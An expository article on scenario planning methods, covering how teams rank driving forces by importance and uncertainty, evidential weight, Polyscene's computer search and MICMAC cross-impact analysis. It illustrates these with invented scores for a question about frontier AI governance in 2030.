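# Ranking the driving forces in AI scenarios, and when to redo the ranking

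## What driving forces are and why scenario planners rank them

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast well. A team writes several different accounts of how the future could go and checks its plans against each of them. The team starts by listing whatever could push events one way or another, which planners call driving forces, or drivers. A workshop can easily produce a hundred drivers, so the team ranks them and builds its accounts on the few at the top, usually two.

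### Scenarios and forecasts

Planners have argued for decades about what counts as a scenario. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) counted the words in 77 published definitions and identified six features. A scenario takes place in the future, deals with outside forces that its authors mostly cannot control, is plausible, has the form of a story, belongs to a set, and differs meaningfully from the others in the set.

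A forecaster says what will probably happen, ideally with a probability, such as a 70% chance that the United States will license AI developers by 2030. A scenario team instead describes several possible worlds and, in the most common version of the method, gives no probabilities. *Plotting Your Scenarios* (Schwartz and Ogilvy, 1998) compares scenarios to hypotheses about different futures, each of which brings out the risks and opportunities in a present decision. Because these scenarios have no probabilities, nobody can score them the way they would score a forecast. The clearest sign of a bad set is that the actual future resembles none of its scenarios.

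Readers also tend to treat scenarios as forecasts. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, warn that working through a chain of events in detail makes people think it more likely than the probabilities of the individual events allow. So a future gains some credibility over those the team left out simply because the team wrote it down.

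### Where the method came from

The modern scenario began in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research group that worked for the US Air Force, where Herman Kahn developed scenarios for an early-warning system (Bradfield, 2012, *Scenario success criteria*). Pierre Wack, a planner at the French arm of the oil company Shell, later borrowed the technique, but his first attempt told managers nothing new. Wack (1985) wrote in *Scenarios* that persisting with scenarios made sense because forecasts had served companies reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but from the early 1970s their errors became more frequent and sometimes enormous. Shell's planners showed senior management a new set of scenarios in 1972. According to *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026), one of them anticipated the tripling of oil prices in 1973.

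Shell-style planning owes much of its fame to a prediction that came true, but one success is weak evidence that a method works. The method may never really have been about prediction, as a 2013 article in Harvard Business Review maintains. Bradfield concludes that practitioners wrote most of the literature and that it is largely anecdotal. Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, founded the consultancy Global Business Network in 1987, according to Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning*, and popularised the method in a 1991 book. People now call the Shell and Global Business Network approach Intuitive Logics. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) say they think the technique is excellent but regret its dominance, because most practitioners do not know that more than two dozen others exist.

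A separate line of work developed in France, where the philosopher Gaston Berger founded a centre for long-term thinking in the 1950s and Bertrand de Jouvenel carried the work on. Both wanted to describe a desirable future and then work out how to reach it. From the mid-1970s Michel Godet added computer programs, among them Micmac, which picks out the key variables in a system. This branch of the French work, called structural analysis, ranks drivers by their effects on one another, whereas an Intuitive Logics team judges each driver directly. In *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) count three main schools. The third also grew partly out of RAND, and its members extend past trends and then adjust them for events that would break them.

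### The terms, applied to one question

Take the question "how tightly will frontier AI be governed in 2030?" Frontier AI, in the definition of the UK Government Office for Science, means highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, at or beyond the level of the most advanced models of the day. The question is the focal question: the question, with a date attached, that the scenarios explore. Schwartz advises teams to start from a decision that somebody has to make, in the summary by the management-training site Mind Tools, and it matters who that somebody is. An AI company can treat regulation as weather. A ministry that is drafting a regulation cannot, because a scenario that already contained its new law would be no use for testing the law. (The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) leaves out all UK government action for this reason.)

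A driver is anything that can affect the answer. Teams often search for drivers under the headings of politics, economics, society, technology, environment and law. For the question about AI, they might list relations between the United States and China, the severity of AI accidents, or access to compute, which is the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Compute matters to governance because it requires expensive chips in large buildings, which regulators can find. Another driver is the quality of open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, so regulators cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copies.

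"The United States passes a licensing law in 2029" is part of the answer, though it looks like a driver. A team that includes such items in its list of drivers will rank them very high merely because the answer depends on itself.

The team judges each driver by its importance and its uncertainty. Importance is how much the answer to the focal question depends on how the driver turns out. Uncertainty is how little anyone knows about which of the driver's plausible outcomes will occur. A driver that scores high on both is a critical uncertainty, and the range between its two extreme but plausible outcomes is an axis. For example, the axis for cooperation between the United States and China could run from a treaty with inspections to an open race.

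The team can drop a driver that is uncertain but unimportant. For example, which chatbot has the most users in 2030 is very uncertain but probably makes little difference to how tightly governments regulate. An important driver with little uncertainty has to stay, but it should be the same in every scenario. Wack called the clearest cases predetermined elements. Burt and Wright's *Pre-determined elements in the business environment* quotes him as defining these as events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. A law that a parliament has passed and that takes effect in two years would be an example.

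### The eight stages

In *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, Wright, Bradfield and Cairns divide the standard process into eight stages. The right-hand column below is an invented example.

| Stage | What the team does | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Setting the agenda | Agrees on the question, the procedure and the time span | How tightly will frontier AI be governed in 2030? |
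| 2. Determining the driving forces | Writes drivers on notes, first individually and then as a group | "Price of AI chips", "a fatal accident" |
| 3. Clustering | Groups related notes and names each group | Notes on chip prices, export rules and data centres become "access to compute" |
| 4. Defining cluster outcomes | Finds two extreme but plausible outcomes for each cluster | Five firms can afford frontier training, or five hundred can |
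| 5. Impact/uncertainty matrix | Places the clusters on a grid and picks the two with the most impact and the most uncertainty | A: US–China cooperation. B: severity of AI accidents |
| 6. Framing the scenarios | Spells out the extremes of both | A1 treaty, A2 open race; B1 no serious accident, B2 a disaster |
| 7. Scoping the scenarios | Combines the extremes and sketches four worlds | A1 with B2: a strict treaty after a disaster |
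| 8. Developing the scenarios | Splits into sub-groups, which write the stories with events, dates and causes | How an accident in 2028 led to a treaty in 2029 |

Clustering reduces many notes to a smaller set of drivers. One of the sample notes that Wright and his co-authors show is numbered 124, which suggests that a single workshop can generate more than 100. Another of their examples combines eight notes, on matters such as interest rates and zoning, into one cluster about the growth of inner-city housing. From stage five onwards, the team treats each cluster as a single driver.

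Published versions of Intuitive Logics have from five steps to fifteen or more, but sorting drivers by importance and uncertainty is a common step. The Dutch public health institute RIVM includes it in its guidance. FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* lets the team keep one to three critical uncertainties, usually two.

### Why a team has to rank

Suppose that each driver has only two possible outcomes. One driver then gives two futures. A second driver doubles that to four, because each of its outcomes can go with each outcome of the first, and every further driver doubles the number again. So n drivers give 2^n combinations:

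- 2 drivers give 4
- 5 drivers give 32
- 10 drivers give 1,024
- 20 drivers give 1,048,576

A team that wrote up one combination a week would need almost twenty years to cover ten drivers. That assumes only two outcomes per driver, a simplification that keeps the count low. With three, as Bishop and colleagues point out, five drivers give 243 combinations (3^5).

Many of these combinations make no sense, and a team can remove the ones that contradict themselves. Morphological analysis does this by systematically comparing the possible outcomes of many drivers. The Government Office for Science used it in getting from 32 combinations to five scenarios. It is an alternative to keeping only two drivers, but somebody still has to choose which drivers to include, and checking for contradictions doesn't show which of the remaining combinations are worth a reader's time. Another difficulty, noted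 in the 2019 review by Wright and colleagues, is that people can hold only a few concepts in mind at once and so struggle, unaided, to think through how a large number of drivers interact.

Ranking reduces the problem to four stories (2^2), one for each combination of outcomes for the top two drivers. But ten drivers form 45 possible pairs, and each pair gives a different set of four scenarios, so at stage five the team picks one set and discards 44. The other eight drivers still have 256 possible combinations (2^8), and in each story the writers settle on one of them, normally the one that suits the plot. Only the top two drivers vary systematically, so a reader who wants to know what happens if the third driver goes the other way may find nothing about it in any of the four stories.

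Suppose, to continue the invented example, that the team chose US–China cooperation and accidents as its two drivers and ranked the quality of open-weight models third. The team could then assume in all four stories, without saying so, that a handful of companies control the best models. A government that tested a licensing scheme on these stories would learn how the scheme works after a disaster or the collapse of a treaty, but not how it works when anyone can download a model as good as the licensed ones, which might be what makes it fail. If the quality of open-weight models had ranked second, two of the four stories would have covered that case.

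This is the best argument against ranking so severely, and Bishop and colleagues more or less concede it when they write that it is "devilishly hard" to capture the uncertainties of the future in two dimensions. A third axis would help, but it would mean eight stories instead of four. Most teams accept two axes because people can remember four stories and argue about them, which seems a fair reason as long as the top two drivers are the right ones.

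### How a ranking can fail

The team may have ranked the drivers wrongly. According to Wright and colleagues' 2019 review, the basic version of Intuitive Logics does nothing to offset differences in seniority within the group, and junior members may keep quiet about opinions their managers would dislike. The list may also leave out important drivers, which the team then can't rank. Wright and colleagues suspect that the standard method leads to plausible but unsurprising scenarios, because people reason forward from familiar causes and whatever is in the news. Bradfield watched groups of MBA students work through a scenario exercise for an imaginary client and found that mental shortcuts and biases narrowed their thinking, though the result may not fully apply to experienced planners.

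A ranking that was sound when it was made can also go out of date. If the United States and China sign the treaty in 2027, cooperation between them will matter as much as before, but it will be much less uncertain, and the two stories about an open race will describe a world that probably won't arrive. A driver that the team placed near the bottom can also become decisive within weeks. The Government Office for Science drew up its first AI scenarios in 2023 and replaced them in June 2026 because AI capabilities, investment, adoption and geopolitics had changed so much. It kept its critical uncertainties almost the same, so in that case the stories went out of date faster than the choice of drivers.

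An outdated ranking and one that was wrong from the start can look identical, since in both cases something happens that the scenarios didn't allow for. If the ranking is only outdated, the same people can score the drivers again by the same procedure and expect a better result. If it was wrong from the start, doing that may well repeat the mistake, so the team has to change who does the ranking or how they do it.

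## Scoring drivers for importance and uncertainty

Most teams rank their drivers on a grid, placing each driver by its scores for importance, which many authors call impact, and uncertainty. The team has to make several choices in the process, and some of them change which drivers rank highest.

### How the grid works

Wulf, Brands and Meissner (2011) give companies unusually detailed instructions in *A scenario-based approach to strategic planning*. Stakeholders rate every driver from 1 to 10 for importance and for uncertainty. The team then plots the drivers on a grid, with uncertainty on the horizontal axis and importance on the vertical axis, and sorts them into three zones: secondary elements (low importance), trends (high importance but low to medium uncertainty, such as the ageing of Germany's population) and critical uncertainties (high importance and high uncertainty).

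The team finally groups the critical uncertainties into two broad themes, which become the axes. A project on European airlines produced six critical uncertainties. Its team grouped economic growth, the expansion of low-cost carriers and passengers' expectations about service and price under "price sensitivity of the customer base". It grouped the openness of markets, the airlines' political influence and geopolitical stability under "regulation of industry in Europe". In the eight-stage method the panel scores the clusters, but here nobody scores the themes. A theme may also be a poor fit for the uncertainties grouped under it. For example, a war that closes airspace falls under geopolitical stability, but it has no obvious place on an axis that runs from light to heavy regulation.

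The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) offers officials a simpler version. Its worksheet *Driver Mapping* (2024) lists equipment including sticky notes, coloured dots for voting and a blank matrix for the drivers. Voting with dots is quick, but it shows how many people favour a driver, not how important they think it is. For example, if everyone has three dots, a driver that they all rank fourth gets none.

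Numerical scores avoid that problem, but the results depend on who does the scoring. In one method Wright and colleagues describe, both insiders and well-informed outsiders rate each driver. If the insiders' ratings for importance and uncertainty are both significantly lower than the outsiders', the organisation has a blind spot. If few people mention a driver in the first round but most rate it high on both scales in the second, it counts as a weak signal. Averaging everyone's scores loses this information.

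Wright and colleagues also describe the Delphi method, in which panel members score anonymously. They then see the mean, the range and one another's reasons, and revise their scores over two or more rounds. Junior staff can disagree with their managers without anyone knowing, and busy people can take part when it suits them.

Placing the drivers on the grid can start long debates, and Wulf and colleagues advise teams to keep these brief and look for compromises. That seems sensible when two people differ by a point, but if half the panel scores a driver 9 and the other half scores it 3, compromising on 6 produces a score that nobody thinks is right.

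### Five drivers and several ways to combine the scores

Suppose a panel of five people scores five drivers from 1 to 5 for the question "how tightly will frontier AI be governed in 2030?" All the numbers are invented. The model gap is how far open-weight models trail the best models that companies keep to themselves.

| Driver | Importance (mean) | Uncertainty (mean) | Product | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
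| US–China cooperation | 4.2 | 4.4 | 18.48 | 8.6 |
| Capability progress | 4.8 | 3.6 | 17.28 | 8.4 |
| Model gap | 3.6 | 4.0 | 14.40 | 7.6 |
| Chip supply | 4.4 | 3.2 | 14.08 | 7.6 |
| Public opinion | 3.2 | 3.8 | 12.16 | 7.0 |

Multiplying the two scores puts the model gap third, while adding them leaves it tied with chip supply. The product equals (sum² − difference²)/4, so when two drivers have the same sum, the one whose scores are closer together has the larger product. The model gap's scores differ by 0.4 and chip supply's by 1.2. A third rule, requiring an importance of at least 4, eliminates the model gap and public opinion, so chip supply comes third.

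Cooperation and capability progress come first and second under all three rules, so a team that keeps only two drivers gets the same axes whichever of them it uses. Other rules can change the axes. *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* (Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, 2022) examines a version of the method in which the team first selects the drivers that bear most broadly and critically on the question, then ranks those by uncertainty alone. If a driver needs an importance of at least 4 to be selected, the axes stay the same. Lowering the minimum to 3.5 admits the model gap, and its uncertainty of 4.0 puts it second. It then replaces capability progress as an axis, even though capability progress is the most important of the five drivers and no panellist has changed a score.

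A good reason to multiply importance by uncertainty is that a driver that makes no difference to the answer deserves no priority, however uncertain it is, and an importance score of zero makes the product zero. But this needs a scale with a true zero, which a scale from 1 to 5 lacks. On that scale, a driver with scores of 5 and 2 ranks above one with scores of 3.1 and 3.1, by 10 to 9.61. If the panel had numbered the same five boxes from 0 to 4, the scores would be 4 and 1 against 2.1 and 2.1, and the first driver would rank below the second, by 4 to 4.41.

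A minimum score for importance also keeps trivial drivers out and doesn't depend on how the boxes are numbered, but it treats 3.9 and 4.0 as different in kind. The cheapest precaution is to calculate the ranking by several rules and see whether the top two change. (Whether a difference of 0.32 means anything with only five panellists is a separate question, about sampling error.)

The classification also depends on where the team draws the lines between the zones. With lines at 3, the middle of the scale, all five drivers are critical uncertainties, so the grid doesn't separate them. When scores bunch together like this, Wulf and colleagues recommend cutting off the unused ends of the scale, which they say improves the picture without manipulating the results. That is true only if the lines stay at the same scores. Suppose the team cuts the importance scale to 3.2 to 4.8 and the uncertainty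 scale to 3.2 to 4.4, then moves the lines to the new midpoints, 4.0 and 3.8. Capability progress and chip supply become trends, the model gap and public opinion become secondary elements, and only cooperation remains a critical uncertainty.

### What a score for uncertainty could mean

Importance is fairly easy to explain to a panel, but uncertainty is harder. Derbyshire and colleagues complain that little of the scenario literature covers what uncertainty applies to or how to measure it. A panellist who gives a driver 4 out of 5 for uncertainty could mean that the possible outcomes are far apart, that experts disagree about it, or that there is little evidence to go on. These often occur together, but any one can occur without the others.

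Suppose polls show the two candidates tied before a presidential election. AI policy may differ greatly depending on who wins, but forecasters agree on the odds and have plenty of evidence.

A panel can disagree about a driver even when each panellist feels certain. For example, half the panel may be sure that AI capabilities will keep improving at their present pace until 2030, while the other half is sure that progress will stall. Each panellist scores the uncertainty at 1 or 2, so the mean is low and the team classifies capability progress as a trend, even though the panel is evenly split on whether it will continue. The team could reveal the split by also asking each panellist which outcome they expect.

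Panel members can also agree when the evidence is thin. Nobody knows much about how voters would react to the first disaster that an AI system causes, but panel members might still give similar answers because they have all read the same commentary.

The panel also needs to know which kind of uncertainty to score. Derbyshire and colleagues use the invented example of a company that mines metals for electric-car batteries and wants to know what it will be worth in five years. One driver is electric-car sales, which could plausibly range from 20 million to 100 million. The panel could be unsure how strongly sales affect the company's value, whether sales might fall outside that range, or whether they will end up closer to 20 million or 100 million.

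They argue that the score should reflect only uncertainty about which extreme a driver will end up closer to. How strongly sales affect the valuation depends on the other drivers, so the team can judge it only when it writes the stories. A team that doubts its extremes will already have set them further apart to allow for that doubt. For US–China cooperation, each panellist would score how unsure they are whether 2030 will look more like a treaty with inspections or an open race.

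### The case for evidential weight

To measure this, Derbyshire and colleagues propose the thinness of the evidence. They take the idea from the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) separates the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence behind it. They illustrate it with an example from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, in which a certain Miss Julie considers bets on three tennis matches:

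- Match A: she knows both players well, has watched them often and expects a match so close that chance will decide it.
- Match B: she knows nothing at all about the players.
- Match C: she knows only that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, so the result is a foregone conclusion, but she doesn't know which is which.

She has no reason to favour either player in any match, so she gives each player a 50% chance. Any measure of uncertainty she calculates from these numbers will be the same for all three matches. Entropy, a standard measure, is one bit each time. Yet many people would bet on match A and refuse to bet on the other two, because they know much more about it.

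Keynes writes P(h/e) for the probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e. A new piece of relevant evidence, e₁, may raise this probability or lower it. On his first definition it increases the evidential weight (EW) either way:

EW(h/e & e₁) > EW(h/e)

Keynes also describes weight as a balance between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance. Derbyshire and colleagues adopt this version and interpret it as the completeness of the evidence. On this definition, new evidence can reduce the weight, because it may show that there is more to find out than anyone thought. If a panel learned of a large secret AI programme in the US or China, it would know more about cooperation between the two countries but could reasonably score that cooperation as more uncertain.

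To apply the measure, the team sorts the evidence about each driver into three kinds. For the Bank of England's interest rate in five years, the evidence that inflation and unemployment influence the rate is conclusive, and the team can look up their past levels. The evidence about inflation five years from now is incomplete, because the team can list the possible levels but can't tell which will occur. The third kind is evidence nobody has yet, about influences nobody has thought of. The team estimates the share of each kind for each driver, and the drivers with the least complete evidence become the axes.

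Derbyshire and colleagues argue that a team only has to compare drivers by how much evidence is missing, and that people can often tell which situation leaves more room for surprises. A long horizon leaves more than a short one, for instance, and a new venture more than a mature business. In the AI example, chip supply would probably score lower on this measure than on a measure of spread, because chip factories take years to build and outsiders can know about them in advance.

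Some comparisons remain ambiguous because one driver can have more conclusive evidence than another and also more room for surprises. Derbyshire and colleagues offer no formula for these cases and leave the planning group to settle them by debate, so two groups could rank the same drivers differently on the same evidence.

Derbyshire and colleagues want teams to build scenarios on the matters they know least about, to counteract the habit of projecting the present into the future. Keynes thought it foolish to give much weight to very uncertain matters when forming expectations, but he noticed that people who follow this advice mostly fall into that habit. Derbyshire and colleagues give the example of Nokia, which had ample evidence about the features that phone buyers then wanted but little about touchscreens and the mobile internet, with which Apple overtook it. However, they picked this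 example knowing how it ended, and they report no trial in which teams that ranked by evidential weight wrote better scenarios than teams that didn't.

### The reply from probability

Advocates of subjective probability, following Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, so they don't need a long record of similar cases to assign one. Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledge that some of these advocates would represent the greatest possible uncertainty about electric-car sales by treating every figure between 20 and 100 million as equally likely. On this view, a probability distribution can represent even ignorance, and the panel can compare drivers by how widely their distributions spread.

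The tennis matches are less of a problem for this view than they seem, because Miss Julie can have probabilities about more than who wins. If each match is the best of three sets, we can ask her how likely the winner of the first set is to win the match. In match A the answer is 75%, because every remaining set is a coin toss. In match C it is close to 100%, because the winner of the first set is almost certainly the professional. In match B it is about 83% if she thinks a player's chance of winning each set is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Her probabilities therefore do reflect the differences in her evidence, because the same piece of news would change them by different amounts in each match.

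This answer relies on knowing everything that can happen in a tennis match. Shell's planners avoided using probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because doing so requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody has for the distant future. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anyone who thinks of a new outcome must take some probability away from the old ones. The economist George Shackle proposed a theory based on disbelief instead. As Wright and colleagues explain, a person who thinks of a new outcome doesn't have to change their disbelief in the existing ones.

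How much this matters depends on the focal question. For 2030, a panel can list most of the plausible outcomes for chip supply or the model gap, and anyone can later check a probability against what happened, which isn't possible with a judgement of evidential weight. For 2050, the list would have large gaps, so the argument for asking how complete the evidence is seems much stronger.

### From two drivers to four stories

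The panel scores drivers one at a time, but whether two drivers work well as axes also depends on how they are correlated. Suppose each axis has two equally likely outcomes. If the drivers are independent, each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. If they go the same way 80% of the time, two combinations have a probability of 40% each and the other two 10% each. If they always go the same way, two of the four scenarios are impossible and the team effectively has one axis.

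A team that chose capability progress and chip supply would run into this problem. Developers need chips to make progress, so the writers would struggle with the story in which chips are scarce and progress is very fast. The scores don't show this, and Wulf and colleagues' instructions include no test for it. Their airline axes may well be correlated, since a geopolitical crisis could both bring new regulation and slow the economy, which would make passengers more sensitive to price. An unlikely combination can still deserve a story if it would be disastrous, but the team should know that it is unlikely. Before settling on the axes, the team can ask what would bring about each of the four combinations. Methods that map the effects between drivers make this check more systematic.

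Independent axes also have drawbacks. Four stories still cover only four of the 32 combinations that five drivers allow, and they leave out the middle of each axis. In 2030, for example, US–China cooperation might amount to little more than a hotline, which falls between a treaty with inspections and an open race.

Wright and colleagues add that each story follows a single chain of causes, although many different chains could lead to the same future. They also think the most important scenarios are often those in which an organisation achieves its objectives spectacularly or fails completely, and that the basic method may never produce them. They recommend an alternative, the backwards logic method, which starts from such extremes and works back to possible causes. According to FoAM's *2x2 uncertainty*, the basic method tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present, which are useful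 for understanding the present but are not what most teams hope for.

People usually defend the 2x2 as cheap and easy to use. Global Business Network developed it when managers had little time and companies were cutting their strategy departments' budgets. Derbyshire and colleagues credit its simplicity and low cost with making it something of a standard, even outside large corporations. The audience for GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* includes people with little or no experience of such methods, and a GO-Science worksheet for scenario workshops allows only 45 to 60 minutes for developing the axes.

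This defence is reasonable, because without a rough grid many organisations would have no scenarios at all. A method that takes little effort also lets a team try more than one pair of drivers. The team could sketch one set of four scenarios on cooperation and capability progress and another on cooperation and the model gap, then check whether its policy fails in any of the eight. The method's ease doesn't justify drawing one grid and treating its four stories as the full range of what could happen.

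### Polyscene: searching for stories by computer

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) automates the step from drivers to stories with a computer search. An analyst still has to decide which drivers matter, but can keep far more than two. The analyst also writes a model of the subject that specifies which events can happen, the preconditions and effects of each, and what each actor wants. The program searches sequences of events up to a maximum length, called the budget, and returns one story for each combination of driver outcomes it can reach.

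A sequence has to meet four conditions to count as a scenario. It must not contain any contradiction the analyst has ruled out, such as an oil embargo by a cartel that has split up. Something the organisation cares about must end up different from how it started. At least one driver must end somewhere the organisation didn't expect. The events must form one connected story in which the actors have reasons for what they do. The program doesn't rank the stories by likelihood, so it doesn't favour familiar futures.

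A simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise shows how Polyscene differs from a 2x2. The two drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East, so a conventional team would write four stories. Limited to three events, Polyscene returns two. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows. Polyscene leaves out a united cartel in a peaceful region because Shell already expected that. It also leaves out a war with a divided cartel because it finds no acceptable way to get there in three events.

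Abdelwahed and colleagues then ran the program on the world as it stood on 1 January 2021 and compared the results with events up to 1 January 2026. Their first case covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The drivers are whether each of the 15 pairs of countries is at war, which allows 32,768 (2^15) combinations. With 65 types of event and a limit of five events, the program found eight combinations. Across those eight, five different pairs go to war. Three of the five did fight: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two pairs (Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States) did not, and neither did any of the ten pairs that the program left at peace.

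Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But the researchers already knew which wars had happened when they chose the six countries and built the model, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than a standalone test. The data for 2021 also included Iran's hostility to Israel and the United States and the sanctions between Russia and Ukraine, so a well-informed person might have named the same three pairs.

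The stories are less convincing than the list of wars. In the story that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for help, although the model's starting data classify Iran as hostile to Ukraine. In the story where the only war is between Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites before Iran fired missiles at an American base.

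The results also depend on the budget. A budget of four events gives 5 combinations, five gives 8, six gives 9 and seven gives 11. The Russia–Ukraine and Iran–US wars were both under way in June 2025, but no combination found with a budget of five includes both, while at least one found with a budget of seven does.

The second case covers disruptions to four shipping routes and a manufacturer that relies on them for parts. For the Strait of Hormuz, the company is instead a refiner that relies on crude oil. The drivers are whether the route is closed, whether ships divert and whether the manufacturer stops a production line. Each route has three possible outcomes: a closure, a diversion or both. Abdelwahed and colleagues don't count the March 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal because they used it to set the model's thresholds. Three of the remaining 11 outcomes occurred, one each at Suez, Panama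 and Baltimore.

The program missed the production stops at Tesla, Volvo and other manufacturers in January 2024. In its model, a manufacturer stops a line only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. Those six events already exceed the budget of five. The program also sometimes got the right outcome for the wrong reason. Ships avoided the Red Sea from December 2023 because of attacks, but in Polyscene's story they do so because of a blocked canal. At Panama the real cause was a drought, and the shipping company Maersk moved its cargo across the isthmus by rail, which the model doesn't include.

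The conflict run took 8.4 seconds on a laptop, so an analyst can easily repeat it when the starting data change. Writing the model is most of the work. For the conflict case, the researchers could start from an existing classification of political events, but for shipping they had to assemble 17 event types from five sources and decide what each one requires and changes. A team working on AI governance would have to do the same for events such as accidents, export bans and the release of open-weight models, and any event it left out could never appear in a story.

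## Ranking drivers by their effects on one another

A panel that scores drivers one at a time can overlook a driver that matters mainly through its effects on the others. Few voters have an opinion about the supply of AI chips, for example, but that supply affects how fast AI improves, which affects things voters do care about. Cross-impact methods try to capture these chains of effects. Roponen and Salo explain in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* that these methods differ in detail but all build scenarios from experts' judgements about pairs of drivers.

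### Structural analysis

The standard tool for structural analysis, the French school's method, is the program MICMAC. Its name is a French abbreviation for multiplying a cross-impact matrix in order to classify variables. A cross-impact matrix is a table with the same drivers down the side and along the top. In each cell the panel records how strongly the driver in that row directly affects the driver in that column, here from 0 (no effect) to 3 (a strong effect). All the scores in this example are invented:

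| Effect of the row on the column | Chips | Capability | Regulation | Concern | Influence (row sum) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip supply | – | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AI capability | 0 | – | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Regulation | 2 | 0 | – | 0 | 2 |
| Public concern | 0 | 0 | 3 | – | 3 |
| Dependence (column sum) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

Capability has the largest total direct influence because it affects both regulation and concern. Chips directly affect only capability, so their score of 3 leaves out their indirect effects through capability. MICMAC accounts for indirect effects by multiplying the matrix by itself. Each cell of the new matrix holds the total strength of the two-step chains from one driver to another, where a chain's strength is the product of the strengths of its links. Through capability, chips affect concern with a strength of 9 (3 × 3) and regulation with a strength of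 3 (3 × 1), for a total of 12. Capability's two-step chains have a strength of 9 through concern and 2 through regulation, for a total of 11, so chips rank first.

| Driver | Direct influence | Direct dependence | Two-step influence | Two-step dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip supply | 3 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| AI capability | 4 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| Regulation | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Public concern | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

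The program then plots each driver's influence against its dependence and sorts the drivers into four classes. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) draws the dividing lines at average influence and average dependence.

- Driving variables have high influence and low dependence. They push the others and are the natural place to intervene.
- Linkage variables are high on both. A change in one of them spreads through the system and comes back to it, so its effects are hard to control.
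- Dependent variables have low influence and high dependence. They mostly show what the others have done.
- Autonomous variables are low on both, and the team can usually drop them.

If a score equal to the average counts as high, the direct scores make chips a driving variable, capability and concern linkage variables, and regulation a dependent variable. On the two-step scores, capability becomes a driving variable and concern a dependent one. A ministry deciding what to act on would therefore get different advice about capability from the same twelve judgements, depending on which scores it used.

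### When to stop multiplying

The chains can be longer than two steps. The usual advice is to keep multiplying the matrix until the order of the drivers stops changing, but in this example that takes many multiplications. Chips lead at two and three steps. Capability leads at four steps, by 78 to 72, and at five. Chips lead again at six and seven, and capability leads at 24.

Two feedback loops cause this. One runs from chips to capability to regulation and back to chips, with a strength of 6 (3 × 1 × 2). The other also passes through concern and has a strength of 54 (3 × 3 × 3 × 2). Because the stronger loop has four links, the scores rise and fall about every four steps, and these swings fade slowly. In the long run, every score grows by the same factor λ at each multiplication, where λ⁴ = 6λ + 54, so λ is about 2.907. The only link from chips goes to capability and has a strength of 3,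 so the score for chips settles at 3/λ times the score for capability, or about 3% higher.

A 3% lead means little here. If the panel had scored the effect of chips on capability as 2 instead of 3, capability would lead by about 30% in the limit.

Multiplication also counts some effects more than once. The 12 points that chips get at two steps are capability's 4 direct points multiplied by 3, so the link from capability to concern raises the scores of both drivers. In longer chains, much of a driver's score comes from its influence on itself. Of the 72 points that chips have at four steps, 54 come from the loop that starts and ends with chips. The feedback is real, but it's odd to include it in a measure of how much chips matter to everything else.

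Panellists can add to the double counting without noticing. Suppose one of them reasons that chips speed up AI and that faster AI worries people, and so enters a 2 for the direct effect of chips on concern. That chain is already in the matrix, so MICMAC will count it again. Chips now lead on the direct scores as well, by 5 to 4. The instructions should tell the panel to leave a cell at 0 if the effect works entirely through another listed driver, although people will find this hard to do consistently with a dozen drivers.

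A driver's influence on the whole system may also differ from its importance for the focal question. If the question is how tightly governments will regulate frontier AI, only the effects that reach regulation count. Concern has the strongest effect on regulation at one step (3), capability at two (9) and chips at three (27). The strongest driver therefore depends on how many steps are counted, and the horizon should help decide that number. If AI progress takes years to change public opinion, and opinion takes years to change the law, a long chain that starts with chips may have little effect by 2030, even if the product of its links is large. MICMAC's multiplication doesn't include how long each link takes, but *MICMAC in Prospective and Foresight Studies* (Balouli, 2026) mentions a variant, MICMAC-T, that adds time to capture delays.

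### What researchers actually do with MICMAC

Balouli counted 921 journal articles on MICMAC from 2016 to 2025. Only 78 of them (8.5%) used it alone, while 487 (52.9%) paired it with interpretive structural modelling (ISM), which arranges factors in a hierarchy. Researchers who combine the two usually replace the strengths of the influences with ones and zeros. *Blueprint for progress*, a study of the Saudi construction industry, is typical. It takes its influence and dependence scores from a reachability matrix, in which a 1 means that one factor affects another directly or through a chain of other factors.

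That is simpler to fill in, but it discards what the invented example relied on. Every driver in the example can reach every other, so the reachability matrix would be all ones. All four drivers would tie on influence and dependence, and the method would not rank them. The same problem arises for any set of drivers that feed back on one another, as the drivers of AI governance probably do.

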